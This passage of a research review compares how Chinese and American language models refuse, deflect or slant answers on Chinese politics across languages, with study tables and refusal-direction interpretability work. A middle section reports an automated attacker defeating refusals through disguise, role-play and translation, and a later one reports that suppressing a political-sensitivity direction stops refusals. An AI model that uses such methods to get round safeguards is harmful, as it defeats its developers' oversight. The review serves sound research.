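Deflections correspond to the "partial help" label, on which the two AI reviewers hardly ever agreed, so how the team combines their labels matters much more here. In the English data, at least one reviewer gave that label to 408 responses, but both gave it to only five. One used it 30 times and the other 383 times. Some of the rise in deflections from 2 to 23 percent may therefore come from how the labels were combined.

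In the recoded results, a "deflection" is a response that gives some of the requested help but qualifies it heavily. The team's coding rules already count a response that only sends the user to official channels as a refusal. Counting every deflection as a failure to help goes too far, so the real gap by place in Chinese is probably between 18 and 32 points.

The team ran the Chinese version only on Chinese models, so the results don't show whether American models also hedge more in Chinese. It also tested the hosted services and counted an answer as a refusal if the platform's content review blocked it, so some of the refusals may come from that review and not from the model's training.

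One result from the Chinese prompts suggests that the limits can apply even when a model is not asked to help with a request. The team asked the models only to classify each request as organizing or not. DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi did so every time, and they correctly labelled 95 percent of the solo political writing as not organizing. Doubao refused 62 of 432 times. All but one of those refusals concerned political organizing in China, and none concerned the charity events.

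### Are refusals harder to get around in Chinese?

Liu and colleagues also tested whether refusals hold when a user rewords the request. They took requests for help with authoritarian acts such as rigging an election or planning a coup, and gave an automated attacker up to 64 tries to get the same content from the model by other means, including disguise, role-play and translation. This table shows the share of initial refusals that the attacker overcame:

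| Model | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 87.5% | 57.6% |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 67.6% | 38.5% |
| Doubao | 69.4% | 83.3% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 73.6% | 84.4% |
| Chinese average | 74.5% | 65.9% |
| American average | 40.7% | 52.1% |

In Chinese, the share of refusals that were overcome was about 30 percentage points lower for DeepSeek and Qwen, but 11 to 14 points higher for Doubao and Kimi. The average does not show this difference. The results are preliminary, and each percentage covers only the requests that a model refused in that language, so the requests may differ between languages.

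For a persistent user, the choice of language could matter as much as the initial refusal rate. But the table can't show how often someone who uses only Chinese could overcome a refusal, because the attacker was allowed to translate. A refusal in Chinese counts as overcome even if the prompt that succeeded was in English.

### Tests of Qwen from 2024 to 2026

Alibaba's models have had the most outside testing, and their results also vary. In June 2024 the developer Leonard Lin asked Alibaba's Qwen2 sensitive questions in both languages. In *An Analysis of Chinese LLM Censorship and Bias with Qwen 2 Instruct*, he reported over 80 percent fewer refusals in Chinese than in English on the same questions, though some of the Chinese replies lectured the user. This was one person's informal test of one model, but Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern two years later, and the result contradicts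 the idea that Chinese models always refuse more in Chinese.

Qwen3 behaved differently from the generation before it. SpeechMap, a public research project that tests which political requests models will fulfil, examined it in May 2025. According to the anoni.net community's *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026), SpeechMap found that censorship of topics critical of China was most thorough in Chinese, present in English, and patchy in Finnish. The hosted Qwen-Max also returned many errors instead of answers, which SpeechMap took as a sign of an additional filter.

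Qwen was more evasive in English in a small test later that year. China Media Project's *Alibaba's AI Bias Problem* (2025) describes the test, in which Qwen was asked in three languages whether negative foreign opinion of China endangers the country's national security. According to Lingua Sinica's summary, the Chinese and Danish answers openly discussed how the government manages opinion, while the English answer redirected the user with stock phrases like those of China's foreign ministry. The test used a single question, so it shows only that deflection isn't confined to Chinese.

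In the autumn of 2026, several companies published measurements of Chinese models, all of them with a commercial interest in the subject:

- **Interpretic AI** put Pan and Xu's questions to Qwen3.8-27B in Chinese. A language model judged 98 of the 113 sensitive ones to have censored answers, or 86.7 percent. For Interpretic's own modified version, which it released at the end of October, the figure was 4 answers.
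- **Hirundo**, which sells evaluation and repair of open models, published its results for Qwen3-Coder on October 21. On its own set of 500 questions, it found censorship, bias or propaganda in 46.6 percent of answers, and in 4.0 percent after its repair.
- **Aleph Alpha**, a German AI company and so a possible competitor, tested models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot on 967 sensitive topics. According to Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026), a Czech report on the test, the models gave balanced answers between 17 and 41 percent of the time.

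As of November 1, the anoni.net community had found no independent replication of the Interpretic and Hirundo results and no response from the Qwen team. Interpretic doesn't identify its judge or report any human checks. A company that offers a way to remove censorship has an incentive to find a lot of it in the original model and very little in its own version.

None of the three results shows a difference between Chinese and English refusals. Interpretic asked its political questions only in Chinese, and Hirundo and Aleph Alpha report totals that mix refusals with other kinds of slanted answer. Interpretic's 86.7 percent is much higher than the 36.5 percent that Pan and Xu measured for DeepSeek, but the gap does not necessarily mean that censorship has grown. Counting only the 115 more sensitive questions would raise DeepSeek's rate to at most 46 percent. Much of the difference may arise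 because Interpretic's judge looked for censored answers, which can include long, fluent ones, while Pan and Xu looked for short apologies.

### Why the tests disagree

The table lists the studies that compared refusals or censorship in the two languages. It also includes *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026), which tested nine models, some Chinese and some not, that accept both images and text.

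| Study | Chinese models | Type of prompt | Measure | Higher in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and Xu | BaiChuan, ChatGLM, DeepSeek | Requests for information | Short reply with a refusal phrase | Chinese |
| Lin | Qwen2 | Sensitive questions | Refusal | English |
| SpeechMap | Qwen3 | Topics critical of China | Censorship | Chinese |
| Liu and colleagues | Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max, Kimi K2.6 | Requests for practical help, about China | No help at all | English |
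| Vision-language study | Several | Images with text | Open refusal | English, slightly |

CAISI's finding of heavier censorship in Chinese for Kimi K2 Thinking belongs with Pan and Xu's and SpeechMap's.

The type of prompt probably explains some of the disagreement. Pan and Xu's questions can have an official answer, such as Beijing's account of Taiwan, which a developer can train a model to give. But there is no approved way to help someone organize a strike or another illegal or unwelcome gathering, except to give vague advice or send them to the authorities. Switching to Chinese may well make models refuse one kind of request more often and the other less often, but nobody seems to have tested both on the same models.

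The definition of refusal can reverse the result even when the responses stay the same. Suppose, in an invented case, that a model gets 100 political questions in each language:

| | Refuses | Deflects | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 35 | 30 | 35 |
| English | 50 | 5 | 45 |

Counting only open refusals gives 15 more in English, while counting every failure to answer gives 10 more in Chinese. Pan and Xu's keyword method is close to the first count, and a judge looking for censorship is close to the second. This could explain why SpeechMap's result differs from Lin's, if Qwen's answers were more evasive in Chinese and more often open refusals in English.

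Differences in how studies define refusal don't explain every disagreement, though. Pan and Xu used a narrow definition and still found more refusals in Chinese, while Liu and colleagues counted some deflections as refusals and still found fewer for China. The age of the models seems to explain this better. Most of Pan and Xu's Chinese models were from 2023, when a short apology was the easiest way to comply with new rules. The vision-language study reaches a similar view of how these models have changed. It found that prompting in Chinese mostly affects how an answer presents the facts and hardly raises refusals.

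Chinese regulation may have encouraged this. The 2025 national standard limits how often a model may refuse acceptable questions, including some about Chinese politics. A developer who tests mainly in Chinese would have good reason to replace Chinese refusals with cautious answers, and less reason to do so in English. Liu and colleagues suggest another motive, that a deflection probably does a company less harm than an outright refusal. There is no direct evidence for either idea, since no developer has disclosed which languages its political training data is in.

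Pan and Xu's prompts and responses are public, with about 100 responses per question, so a researcher could settle the question by calculating each model's disagreement rate and subtracting the ordinary variation between runs. Repeating the test on current models, with separate labels for refusal, deflection and full answers, would show whether models now refuse Chinese users less often or just more politely.

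## When the models do answer, does the content change with the language?

In most tests it does. Answers to questions about China tend to be closer to Beijing's position when the models are asked in Chinese than in English. American models shift in the same direction, so safety training by Chinese developers can't be the only cause.

The change is easy to miss because the answer can be fluent and polite. A model might describe a photograph of a detention facility in Xinjiang as a "vocational skills education and training center", and a count of refusals would record that as an ordinary answer. This is called state-aligned framing because the answer presents the matter in the terms of official Chinese government positions.

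### How researchers score slant

One method is to label each answer separately, as *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* does. The language models Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 judged every response against a list of facts that a faithful answer should convey. A response counted as state-aligned only if it systematically favored the official account. Calling detention "vocational training" counted, but neutrally mentioning that someone was convicted of inciting subversion or making a random factual error did not.

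*State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) used another method, which compares a model's Chinese and English answers to the same question. A judge picked the answer that reflected better on the question's subject. If language makes no difference, the Chinese answer should be picked about half the time. The method doesn't require a definition of propaganda, but it measures only the difference between the languages. A model that praised the government equally in both would also score 50 percent.

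In the vision-language study, three human experts labelled the same 200 responses. Any two agreed on refusal 97 percent of the time, but on framing only 65 percent of the time. A majority labelled 41 of the responses state-aligned. Of the two model judges, Claude flagged 21 responses, 18 of which matched the experts' labels, and GPT-5.5 flagged 20, of which 19 matched. Both judges rarely flagged a response wrongly but missed more than half of the state-aligned ones, so the study's rates of state-aligned framing are probably too low.

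If the judge misses the same share of cases in each language, the ratio between the two languages isn't distorted. If framing were equally common in both languages, Claude would have had to catch about 64 percent of the Chinese cases and 24 percent of the English ones to produce the gap the study found. That seems unlikely, though a smaller imbalance could have enlarged the gap.

Judges do better when the task is narrower. *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1* (2025) compared DeepSeek-R1 with OpenAI's o3-mini-high, using GPT-4o as the judge with a written rubric and having a person check part of the results. According to the vision-language study, agreement in this comparison was 0.81 to 0.91 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

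### State-aligned framing in nine vision-language models

The team tested nine small, open-weight models: seven Chinese models, Mistral's Pixtral and Meta's Llama 3.2. Some prompts used 200 images on sensitive subjects, such as the 1989 photograph of a man facing a column of tanks, and asked only for a description. Others had no image and named the subject in text. The team ran every prompt three times in each language, which gave 21,708 responses.

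The table shows the share of responses with state-aligned framing. The last two columns are calculated here from the published rates.

| Models | Chinese prompts | English prompts | Gap in points | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All nine | 15.98% | 5.85% | 10.1 | 3.1 |
| Seven Chinese | 18.7% | 7.1% | 11.6 | 3.0 |
| Two others | 6.4% | 1.6% | 4.8 | 4.2 |

The slightly lower refusal rate in Chinese, a difference of 1.5 points, is too small to account for the 10-point rise.

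Prompting in Chinese multiplied the odds of state-aligned framing by three or four in both Chinese and other models. (The odds of an event with probability p are p ÷ (1 − p).) A regression that also accounts for the developer's country and the type of prompt estimates the factor at 3.7, with no significant difference between the two groups. But the Chinese models started from a higher rate in English, so a similar factor produced a larger rise in percentage points.

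The overall rates understate how often a user of an ordinary chatbot might see state-aligned responses. When the prompt named a person or event in text, 36.5 percent of responses were state-aligned, compared with 9.8 percent when the model got a picture of the same subject. The rate may be lower for pictures because the models didn't always recognize the person shown.

Language affected how often the models reframed a subject much more than how they reframed it. In both languages, about 75 percent of the state-aligned responses replaced something sensitive with something harmless, such as describing a military parade instead of the 1989 tanks. Searching for refusal phrases would have detected under 5 percent of state-aligned responses.

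The slant also grew over four generations of Alibaba's Qwen models. The state-aligned share rose from 4.8 to 33.0 percent, while refusals fell from 9.0 to 4.6 percent. These figures combine the two languages. The generations differ in size and design as well as in training, so the study doesn't show whether a change in Alibaba's safety data caused the rise.

### Separating the prompt language from the developer

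*Bias in the East, Bias in the West* (Lim and Röttger, 2026) compares the effect of language with the effect of the developer by giving two American and two Chinese models the same prompts in both languages. Each prompt combines a political issue with an everyday writing request, such as a letter to one's boss or the plot of a novel. The study used 30 issues about China from American news and 30 about the United States from Chinese news, each framed in three ways. With 100 writing requests and two languages, that makes 60 × 100 × 3 × 2 = 36,000 prompts for each model.

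Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash rated each response on a five-point scale from entirely favorable to entirely critical, with a separate label for refusals. Its F1 score against 500 human-labelled responses was 0.81 in English and 0.80 in Chinese, so differences in its accuracy are unlikely to explain a gap between the languages.

These are the results for the issues about China, with the two favorable labels added together and the two critical ones added together:

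| Model | Favorable, English | Favorable, Chinese | Critical, English | Critical, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 11.2% | 31.3% | 33.4% | 17.9% |
| Llama-3.3 | 11.9% | 22.0% | 39.7% | 32.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 16.1% | 38.0% | 34.1% | 14.8% |
| Qwen3 | 12.8% | 39.0% | 27.1% | 10.8% |

All four models wrote more favorably about China in Chinese than in English. In English, all four, including the Chinese models, wrote critically more often than favorably, but in Chinese only Llama did.

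Lim and Röttger measured the size of each effect with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two sets of labels have the same distribution and grows as they move apart:

divergence(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log(P ÷ M) + ½ Σ Q log(Q ÷ M)

P and Q are the shares of each label in two sets of responses, and M is the mean of P and Q. For the language effect, the two sets are the English and Chinese responses of models from one country. For the developer effect, they are the responses of American and Chinese models in one language. The average was 0.0663 for language and 0.0559 for developer, a small but statistically significant difference. Language had more influence on most issues about China, and the developer's country had more influence on many issues about the United States.

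Translation may account for some of the language effect. The issue "Xi Jinping's approach to governance" was among the five with the largest shifts for GPT-4o-mini, Llama and Qwen3. The Chinese version uses *zhìguó zhī dào*, roughly "the way of governing a country", which sounds more dignified than the English and might elicit praise by itself.

### Tests of current models

In *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, Ozerov (2026) tested newer models for the evaluation company Vals AI. He asked Chinese, American and other models hundreds of sensitive questions about China in five languages and scored their answers from −1 (least pro-China) to +1 (most pro-China), with mixed answers at 0. Most models, American ones included, gave more pro-China answers in Simplified Chinese, the script of mainland China, than in English, Russian or Spanish. The differences between languages were much larger in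 the Chinese models.

Chinese models don't always follow the official line, however. When asked in English whether China violates human rights, Zhipu's GLM-5.3 Flash answered yes and cited documentation by the United Nations and others. Ozerov also found that forcing models to answer yes or no sometimes changed the results substantially, so a multiple-choice test may not predict how a model answers in conversation.

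On Aleph Alpha's benchmark, Claude Sonnet 5 gave balanced answers 70 percent of the time and Mistral Small 92 percent, both far more often than the Chinese models. Jarvis AI's report on the benchmark gives no results by prompt language.

Some tests have found little or no difference between languages:

- *Controlling information in the age of AI* describes a test of three Chinese chatbots with over 100 prompts on about 30 topics. Questions in English, French and Japanese got almost the same refusals and official phrases as questions in Mandarin.
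- NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, gave five Chinese chatbots ten false claims from state-affiliated media. The Decoder reports that the chatbots repeated the claims or dodged the question 60 percent of the time in English and 66.7 percent in Mandarin.
- *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on Taiwan's sovereignty. DeepSeek and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored 1 out of 10 in both languages, while several Western models did worse in Chinese than in English.

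These tests concentrated on subjects where Beijing's position is firmest. A model that already scores 1 out of 10 in English has almost no room to do worse in Chinese. Tests that include milder subjects, like Lim and Röttger's, leave more room for a language effect. This difference probably explains much of the disagreement.

### State media in the training data

American companies don't have to follow China's content rules, so something else must explain why their models' answers change with the language. Waight and colleagues looked for an explanation in training data.

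Researchers first searched CulturaX, a public collection of web text in many languages, for passages that matched news scripted or curated by the Chinese state. Comparing runs of five words, they found matches in 3.1 million Chinese documents, or 1.64 percent of the Chinese part, a rate about 41 times that for Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, the share was as high as 24 percent. State media therefore make up much more of the text a model can learn from about Chinese politics than of Chinese web text overall. One reason for the matches, Brandon Stewart explains in Princeton SPIA's *The Impact of Government-Controlled Media on LLMs* (2026), is that newspapers, apps and ordinary websites copy the same phrases from each other.

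The team then checked whether commercial models had learned this text. When given the first half of a distinctive state-media phrase, the models reproduced the second half 3 to 10 percent of the time, at least as often as they completed phrases from the general web.

A model can memorize a phrase without adopting its point of view, so *How state coordinated media exposure during pretraining shapes model responses* also reports an experiment. The researchers continued the pretraining of Meta's Llama-2-13b on three kinds of Chinese text: news scripted by the state, other news from state-controlled outlets, and general web text from CulturaX. They then compared its answers with those of the original model. All three kinds of text made answers in Chinese about China more favorable to the government, and scripted news had the strongest effect. After just 6,400 documents of scripted news, the retrained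 model gave the more favorable answer in about 80 percent of comparisons.

This is the best evidence of a cause, because the team changed the training text and kept the starting model the same, but it doesn't show how large the effect is in a commercial model. Llama 2 was trained mostly on English, so a few thousand Chinese documents may have shifted it more than they would shift a model trained on a lot of Chinese. The result for general web text also suggests that almost any large sample of the Chinese web would push a model somewhat in the same direction.

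Finally, the team asked American models 828 questions about leaders, countries and institutions in both languages. *State Media Influences LLM Responses*, a summary of the paper, reports how bilingual human judges compared the answers of two of the models, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet. The judges found the Chinese answer more favorable 75.3 percent of the time on questions about China and 52.8 percent of the time, close to chance, on questions about other countries, so the models weren't simply more polite in Chinese. Fortune reports that with language models as judges, the figures ranged from 68.8 percent for Claude Sonnet to 88.2 percent for Claude Opus.

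The pattern extends beyond China. In a comparison of 37 countries, each home to most speakers of its main language, models tended to be more favorable to governments of countries with less press freedom when answering in the local language than in English. Claude 3 Sonnet's local-language answer was the more favorable one 75 percent of the time in countries with the least press freedom and 54 percent of the time in those with the most. This is only a correlation across countries, but Chinese safety training can hardly explain why a model would give more favorable answers about other authoritarian governments in their own languages.

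*Model Audit*, the team's update of the experiment, found the same pattern in newer models. All nine models tested, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, gave more favorable answers about Chinese leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English.

### Could Chinese safety training reach American models?

American models may not show the effect of training data alone, because developers now train models partly on text that other models wrote, and a Chinese model's political training can reach a foreign one that way. Jarvis AI reports that Nvidia's Nemotron Cascade 2 followed the party line in 17 percent of its answers on the Aleph Alpha benchmark, and that about 3,500 of its 9.3 million later training examples came from DeepSeek and Qwen models. Aleph Alpha suggests that these examples were the cause, but it hasn't tested this by training the model without them.

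Something similar might have happened at the French company Mistral. For the newsletter article *Europe, we have a problem*, Mendès France (2026) asked Mistral Medium about camps in Xinjiang. The model denied that the camps existed in 69 of 70 answers in Chinese and in none of 10 in French and English. American models denied it in 2 of 138 answers. If ordinary Chinese web text were enough to cause the denials, the American models should have denied the camps more often. Mistral's training data must differ from theirs, but the test can't show whether the difference is text from Chinese models.

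Leakage can't explain the whole shift in American models, though. GPT-3.5 came out in 2022, before there were Chinese chatbots to copy from, yet Fortune reports that its Chinese answers were the more favorable ones 72.6 percent of the time.

### Do Chinese models shift more than American ones?

A defender of the safety-training explanation could still argue that Chinese models shift more than American ones, and that the extra shift comes from their developers' political training. The table shows the two studies that allow this comparison. The figures for Lim and Röttger are averages for two models from each country.

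| Study | Effect of asking in Chinese | Non-Chinese models | Chinese models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision-language study | State-aligned answers, rise in points | 4.8 | 11.6 |
| Vision-language study | State-aligned answers, odds multiplied by | 4.2 | 3.0 |
| Lim and Röttger | Favorable answers about China, rise in points | 15.1 | 24.1 |
| Lim and Röttger | Favorable answers about China, odds multiplied by | 2.8 | 3.7 |

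The Chinese models shifted by more percentage points than the other models in both studies, as they did in Ozerov's tests. The other models' shift was 41 percent as large in the vision-language study and 63 percent as large in Lim and Röttger's. If the shift in the other models comes from web text alone, then web text would explain roughly half of the shift in the Chinese models.

The excess is less certain than it looks. It disappears in the vision-language study when measured in odds, and each study has only two models from outside China. Those models also differ from one another. In Lim and Röttger's results, the favorable share rose by 20.1 points for GPT-4o-mini and 10.1 for Llama, compared with 21.9 for DeepSeek-V3.

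The results on American issues support the reply better. When the prompts were in Chinese, the share of critical answers about these issues rose from 19.2 to 30.2 percent for DeepSeek-V3 and from 19.0 to 30.4 percent for Qwen3. It fell from 10.5 to 8.1 percent for GPT-4o-mini and from 17.8 to 16.3 percent for Llama. Because the Chinese and American models moved in opposite directions, an effect common to all models can't explain the changes. Pretraining could still be the cause, since Chinese developers may use more Chinese text than American developers do, or choose different text.

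Comparing a model's answers in the two languages can also hide the largest difference between developers. DeepSeek V4 Pro's Chinese answers about China won only 59 percent of comparisons with its English ones, so the model looks nearly consistent. *Model Audit* attributes the small gap to the English answers already being strongly pro-China. For example, the model called China's political system a "whole-process people's democracy" in English, a phrase from official speeches.

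To deal with this problem, *Cross-Model Audit* ranks all nine models in both languages on a single scale. It uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each competitor a strength s so that

probability that A beats B = s(A) ÷ (s(A) + s(B))

Two judges compared the models' answers to see which were more favorable to China. DeepSeek V4 Pro ranked first in both languages. Its odds against an average model were about 40 to 1, which means its answer would be judged more favorable in about 98 percent of comparisons. American models trained on the same kind of web text scored far lower in English, so the most likely cause is DeepSeek's own choices of data or training. The result excludes questions that a model refused in either language, which were 22.5 percent of questions for DeepSeek, and one of the two judges was a DeepSeek model.

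Chinese models therefore differ from the others by more than the shift between languages that all the models share. Part of that difference is in their English answers, so measuring only the gap between each model's answers in the two languages misses it.

### Does the script or the language of the answer matter?

People in mainland China write in Simplified characters, while Taiwan and Hong Kong, where publishers have been freer to criticize Beijing, use Traditional ones. If a model's slant comes from the text it learned from in each script, it should be less favorable to China in Traditional Chinese. Ozerov found a difference in this direction, but it was small in free-form answers and much stronger in multiple-choice ones. The vision-language study also cites work by Ahmed and colleagues that detected censorship bias even in Western models by comparing the two scripts.

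The retraining experiment may explain why the difference is small. Training Llama 2 on state media also made its answers more favorable in other languages, especially those with similar writing systems, such as Traditional Chinese and Japanese. Many characters are identical in both Chinese scripts, so what a model learns from mainland news probably also affects its answers in Traditional Chinese.

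A model might also take the user's language as a hint about which answer the user expects. Ozerov tested this idea by telling models which country the company using them was in. Some models gave answers more favorable to China when the company was in mainland China than when it was in the United States. A stated location can therefore change the slant by itself, which the statistics of text in each language wouldn't predict.

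Most of these experiments change the language of the question and the answer together. In the vision-language study, human raters found that the model replied in the language of the prompt about 99 percent of the time. A tester could separate the two by asking in English for an answer in Chinese, and in Chinese for an answer in English. If the slant comes from phrases the model picks up while writing Chinese, it should appear in Chinese answers to English questions. If it comes from what the model infers about the user, it should follow the language of the question. The difference would matter, for example, to a journalist in London who asks a model in English to draft an article for Chinese readers.

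## Do the two languages share one refusal mechanism?

Chinese and English largely share one refusal mechanism for harmful requests, at least in the small open-weight models whose internals researchers have studied. Harmful requests differ from harmless ones in a model's activations in a similar way in both languages. However, some models answer political questions in English but refuse them, or give the official account, in Chinese. The most likely reason is that models recognize a sensitive topic and choose a response to it in separate steps.

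### How to compute a refusal direction

A model processes a prompt in a series of layers, and at each layer it represents the prompt as a long list of numbers, its activations. In Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B the list has 3,584 numbers, so each prompt is a point in a space of 3,584 dimensions. If the model treats harmful prompts differently from harmless ones, the two kinds should tend to lie in different places. A researcher averages the activations for many harmful prompts and subtracts the average for harmless ones:

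r = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless)

The result, r, is the refusal direction, which points from the average harmless prompt to the average harmful one. Both averages come from prompts in the same language, so features that mark the text as Chinese or English mostly cancel out.

Here is an invented example with two dimensions and two prompts of each kind:

| | Harmful prompts | Average | Harmless prompts | Average | Direction |
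|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | (6, 2), (6, 4) | (6, 3) | (2, 0), (2, 2) | (2, 1) | (4, 2) |
| Chinese | (5, 5), (5, 7) | (5, 6) | (2, 3), (2, 5) | (2, 4) | (3, 2) |

Cosine similarity measures how closely two arrows point the same way. It is 1 for the same direction and 0 for arrows at right angles:

cosine = (4×3 + 2×2) ÷ (√20 × √13) = 16 ÷ 16.1 ≈ 0.99

The Chinese points lie higher than the English ones, but the two arrows are almost parallel. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two random arrows would have a cosine similarity very close to 0.

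A high cosine doesn't mean that the model separates harmful from harmless prompts equally well in both languages. A common measure of separation is the silhouette score. For each point, let a be its average distance to the other points in its own group and b its average distance to the points in the other group. The score is the average of

(b − a) ÷ max(a, b)

It is near 1 when the groups are tight and far apart, and near 0 when they overlap. In the example it is 0.57 for English and 0.46 for Chinese, because the Chinese groups are closer to each other but each is just as spread out as in English.

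### Chinese and English in PolyRefuse

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) made these comparisons across 14 languages in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*. Their dataset, PolyRefuse, consists of English prompts from public collections and Google translations of those prompts into 13 other languages, including Chinese. They tested models from four families: Qwen2.5, Meta's Llama 3, Google's Gemma 2, and Yi from the Chinese company 01.AI. For each language, they computed the refusal direction from 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts and kept 572 other harmful prompts for testing.

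Wang and colleagues found that the refusal directions were approximately parallel across languages. They show the cosines in shaded charts and give no single figure for Chinese and English, but in Qwen2.5-7B the similarity was highest around layers 15 to 19 of 28. For comparison, *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) reports cosines of about 0.90 between English and several Indian languages in another multilingual model, for a direction that marks harmful prompts. Wang and colleagues also found that the direction from one language controls refusal in the others, as long as the model reliably refuses harmful requests in the first language.

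The method may make the languages look more alike than they are. Before averaging, it dropped harmful prompts that the model seemed unlikely to refuse, so the Chinese direction comes from Chinese prompts on which safety training already works.

The languages differed more in how clearly the models separated the two kinds of prompt:

| Model | Harmful requests answered, English | Harmful requests answered, Chinese | Separation, English | Separation, Chinese |
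|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.6% | 14.9% | 0.39 | 0.20 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.9% | 11.9% | 0.50 | 0.23 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.4% | 3.1% | 0.31 | 0.28 |

Qwen2.5-7B answered 30 more of the 572 harmful requests in Chinese than in English. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, used the same test prompts with a different judge and got a similar result, with refusal rates of 89.5 percent in English and 81.3 percent in Chinese. The model refused only 0.4 percent of harmless prompts in each language, so it wasn't more reluctant to answer in English in general.

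Wang and colleagues attribute such failures to the weaker separation. In their account, the refusal direction is the same, but harmful Chinese prompts lie less clearly on the harmful side. This explanation is incomplete, because a model can evidently separate the prompts fairly well and still not refuse. In their own results for Qwen2.5-7B, the separation score for Yoruba, a West African language, was 0.29, higher than for Chinese, yet the model answered 74 percent of harmful Yoruba requests.

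Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, repeated the analysis on Qwen2.5-14B with languages that have little training text. The refusal direction for Belarusian was close to the English one, but the directions for Bashkir, Tajik and Yoruba were not. Refusal directions in a multilingual model therefore aren't always parallel across languages, though they are more likely to be for Chinese, which has abundant training text.

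### Does the test make separation too easy?

PolyRefuse's harmless prompts come from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions, and differ from harmful requests in much besides harm, such as length and subject. To check how much this matters, Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, to detect harmful prompts in English. They then applied it unchanged to other languages in Qwen2.5-7B.

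The probe's score is the probability that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so guessing would score 0.5. With Alpaca prompts as the harmless set, the probe scored 0.999 in Mandarin. With prompts from XSTest, where harmless questions resemble harmful ones, it scored 0.964, compared with 0.997 in English. A rule based only on prompt length scored 0.69 with Alpaca and 0.53 with XSTest.

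Most of what Qwen2.5-7B encodes about harm in English therefore carries over to Chinese. The loss was still larger than for French or Spanish, but some of it may come from translation, since the back-translated Mandarin prompts matched the English originals less closely.

PolyRefuse's machine-translated prompts also contain little Chinese slang. A request that uses a term like *pǎofēn* might produce very different activations from those prompts.

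The strongest evidence against a fully shared mechanism comes from *When Safety Speaks a Language* (Upadhyaya and Sikdar, 2026). Upadhyaya and Sikdar used sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations into many narrower features, and picked the features that best predicted whether a response would be harmful. They tested eight languages in three models, including Qwen2.5-7B. In that model's late layers, Chinese shared many of these features with Arabic, Indonesian, Russian and Vietnamese. English was the most isolated, with a cosine similarity of at most 0.25 to any other language, compared with 0.68 between Arabic and Russian.

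This doesn't contradict the parallel directions outright. The refusal direction averages over everything that differs between two sets of prompts, and the layers where the two languages' directions are most similar in Qwen2.5-7B are mostly in the middle of the network. Upadhyaya and Sikdar selected only five features per language and tied them to the model's responses. Chinese and English could share a broad distinction between harmful and harmless requests but differ in the details later, when the model is about to write.

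### Recognizing a topic and choosing a response

The step between the prompt and the response is easier to see with political questions. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (Frank, 2026) studied nine open-weight models from five developers. "Detection" means that a model's activations show whether a topic is sensitive. "Routing" is the learned step that turns that information into a policy, such as refusing, giving the official account or answering factually.

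Frank tested detection with 24 questions about subjects such as Tiananmen and Xinjiang and 24 matched questions about other topics. A probe separated the two groups perfectly in every model, but this is weak evidence because a probe also perfectly separated food from technology, and even prompts with randomly shuffled labels. With only 48 prompts and up to 4,096 numbers for each, a dividing line almost always exists. So Frank trained the probe on five political topics and tested it on a sixth. Accuracy at the best layer was between 93.8 and 100 percent in eight models, compared with about 50 percent for shuffled labels. The models therefore represent something general about political sensitivity, though two of the six topics had only one sensitive question each.

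Models with similar probe results responded very differently. Human reviewers found state-aligned framing in 94 percent of Qwen2.5-7B's Chinese answers but in none of GLM-4's, and 88 percent of GLM-4's were accurate. Yi-1.5-9B also detected political content but refused none of the English questions and only one of the 16 Chinese ones.

Frank also tested whether the political direction affects responses by suppressing it in four models. Refusals stopped, while suppressing unrelated directions, such as one for formality, had much smaller effects. This supports a causal role, but accuracy improved less than the paper suggests. Across three of the models, accurate answers rose only from 15 to 17 out of 32, because most of the answers were already acceptable. The fourth, Qwen3-8B, often described the wrong event, such as Pearl Harbor instead of Tiananmen.

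*How Alignment Routes* (Frank, 2026), a follow-up study, found that in Qwen3-8B the signal for a sensitive topic forms at layers 15 and 16. A component at layer 17 then helps to start the refusal, and later components strengthen it. This fits the idea of two steps, but it provides little evidence about most political topics. Qwen3-8B refused only nine of 120 sensitive prompts, and eight of those nine were about Tiananmen.

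The distinction also fits Liu and colleagues' finding that several Chinese models can correctly classify political requests that they refuse to help with.

### GLM-Z1 and the change of language

In *Detection Is Cheap*, GLM-Z1, a 9-billion-parameter reasoning model from Zhipu, gave detailed answers to all 32 politically sensitive questions in English, including provocative ones about Tiananmen. In Chinese, it refused questions about Tiananmen, Hong Kong and censorship. Frank reports that six of eight models answered factually in English but refused or slanted their answers in Chinese.

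This table gives the number of refusals, calculated from the published percentages. The last column is an automatic judge's score for the answers that weren't refusals, from 1 (neutral) to 5 (the official line).

| Model | Refused in English, of 32 | Refused in Chinese, of 16 | Slant in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-Z1 | 0 | 3 | 3.75 |
| GLM-4 | 0 | 3 | 1.08 |
| Phi-4 (Microsoft) | 0 | 3 | 1.83 |
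| DeepSeek-R1 (7B) | 0 | 2 | 3.54 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4 | 4 | 4.83 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2 | 1 | 4.33 |
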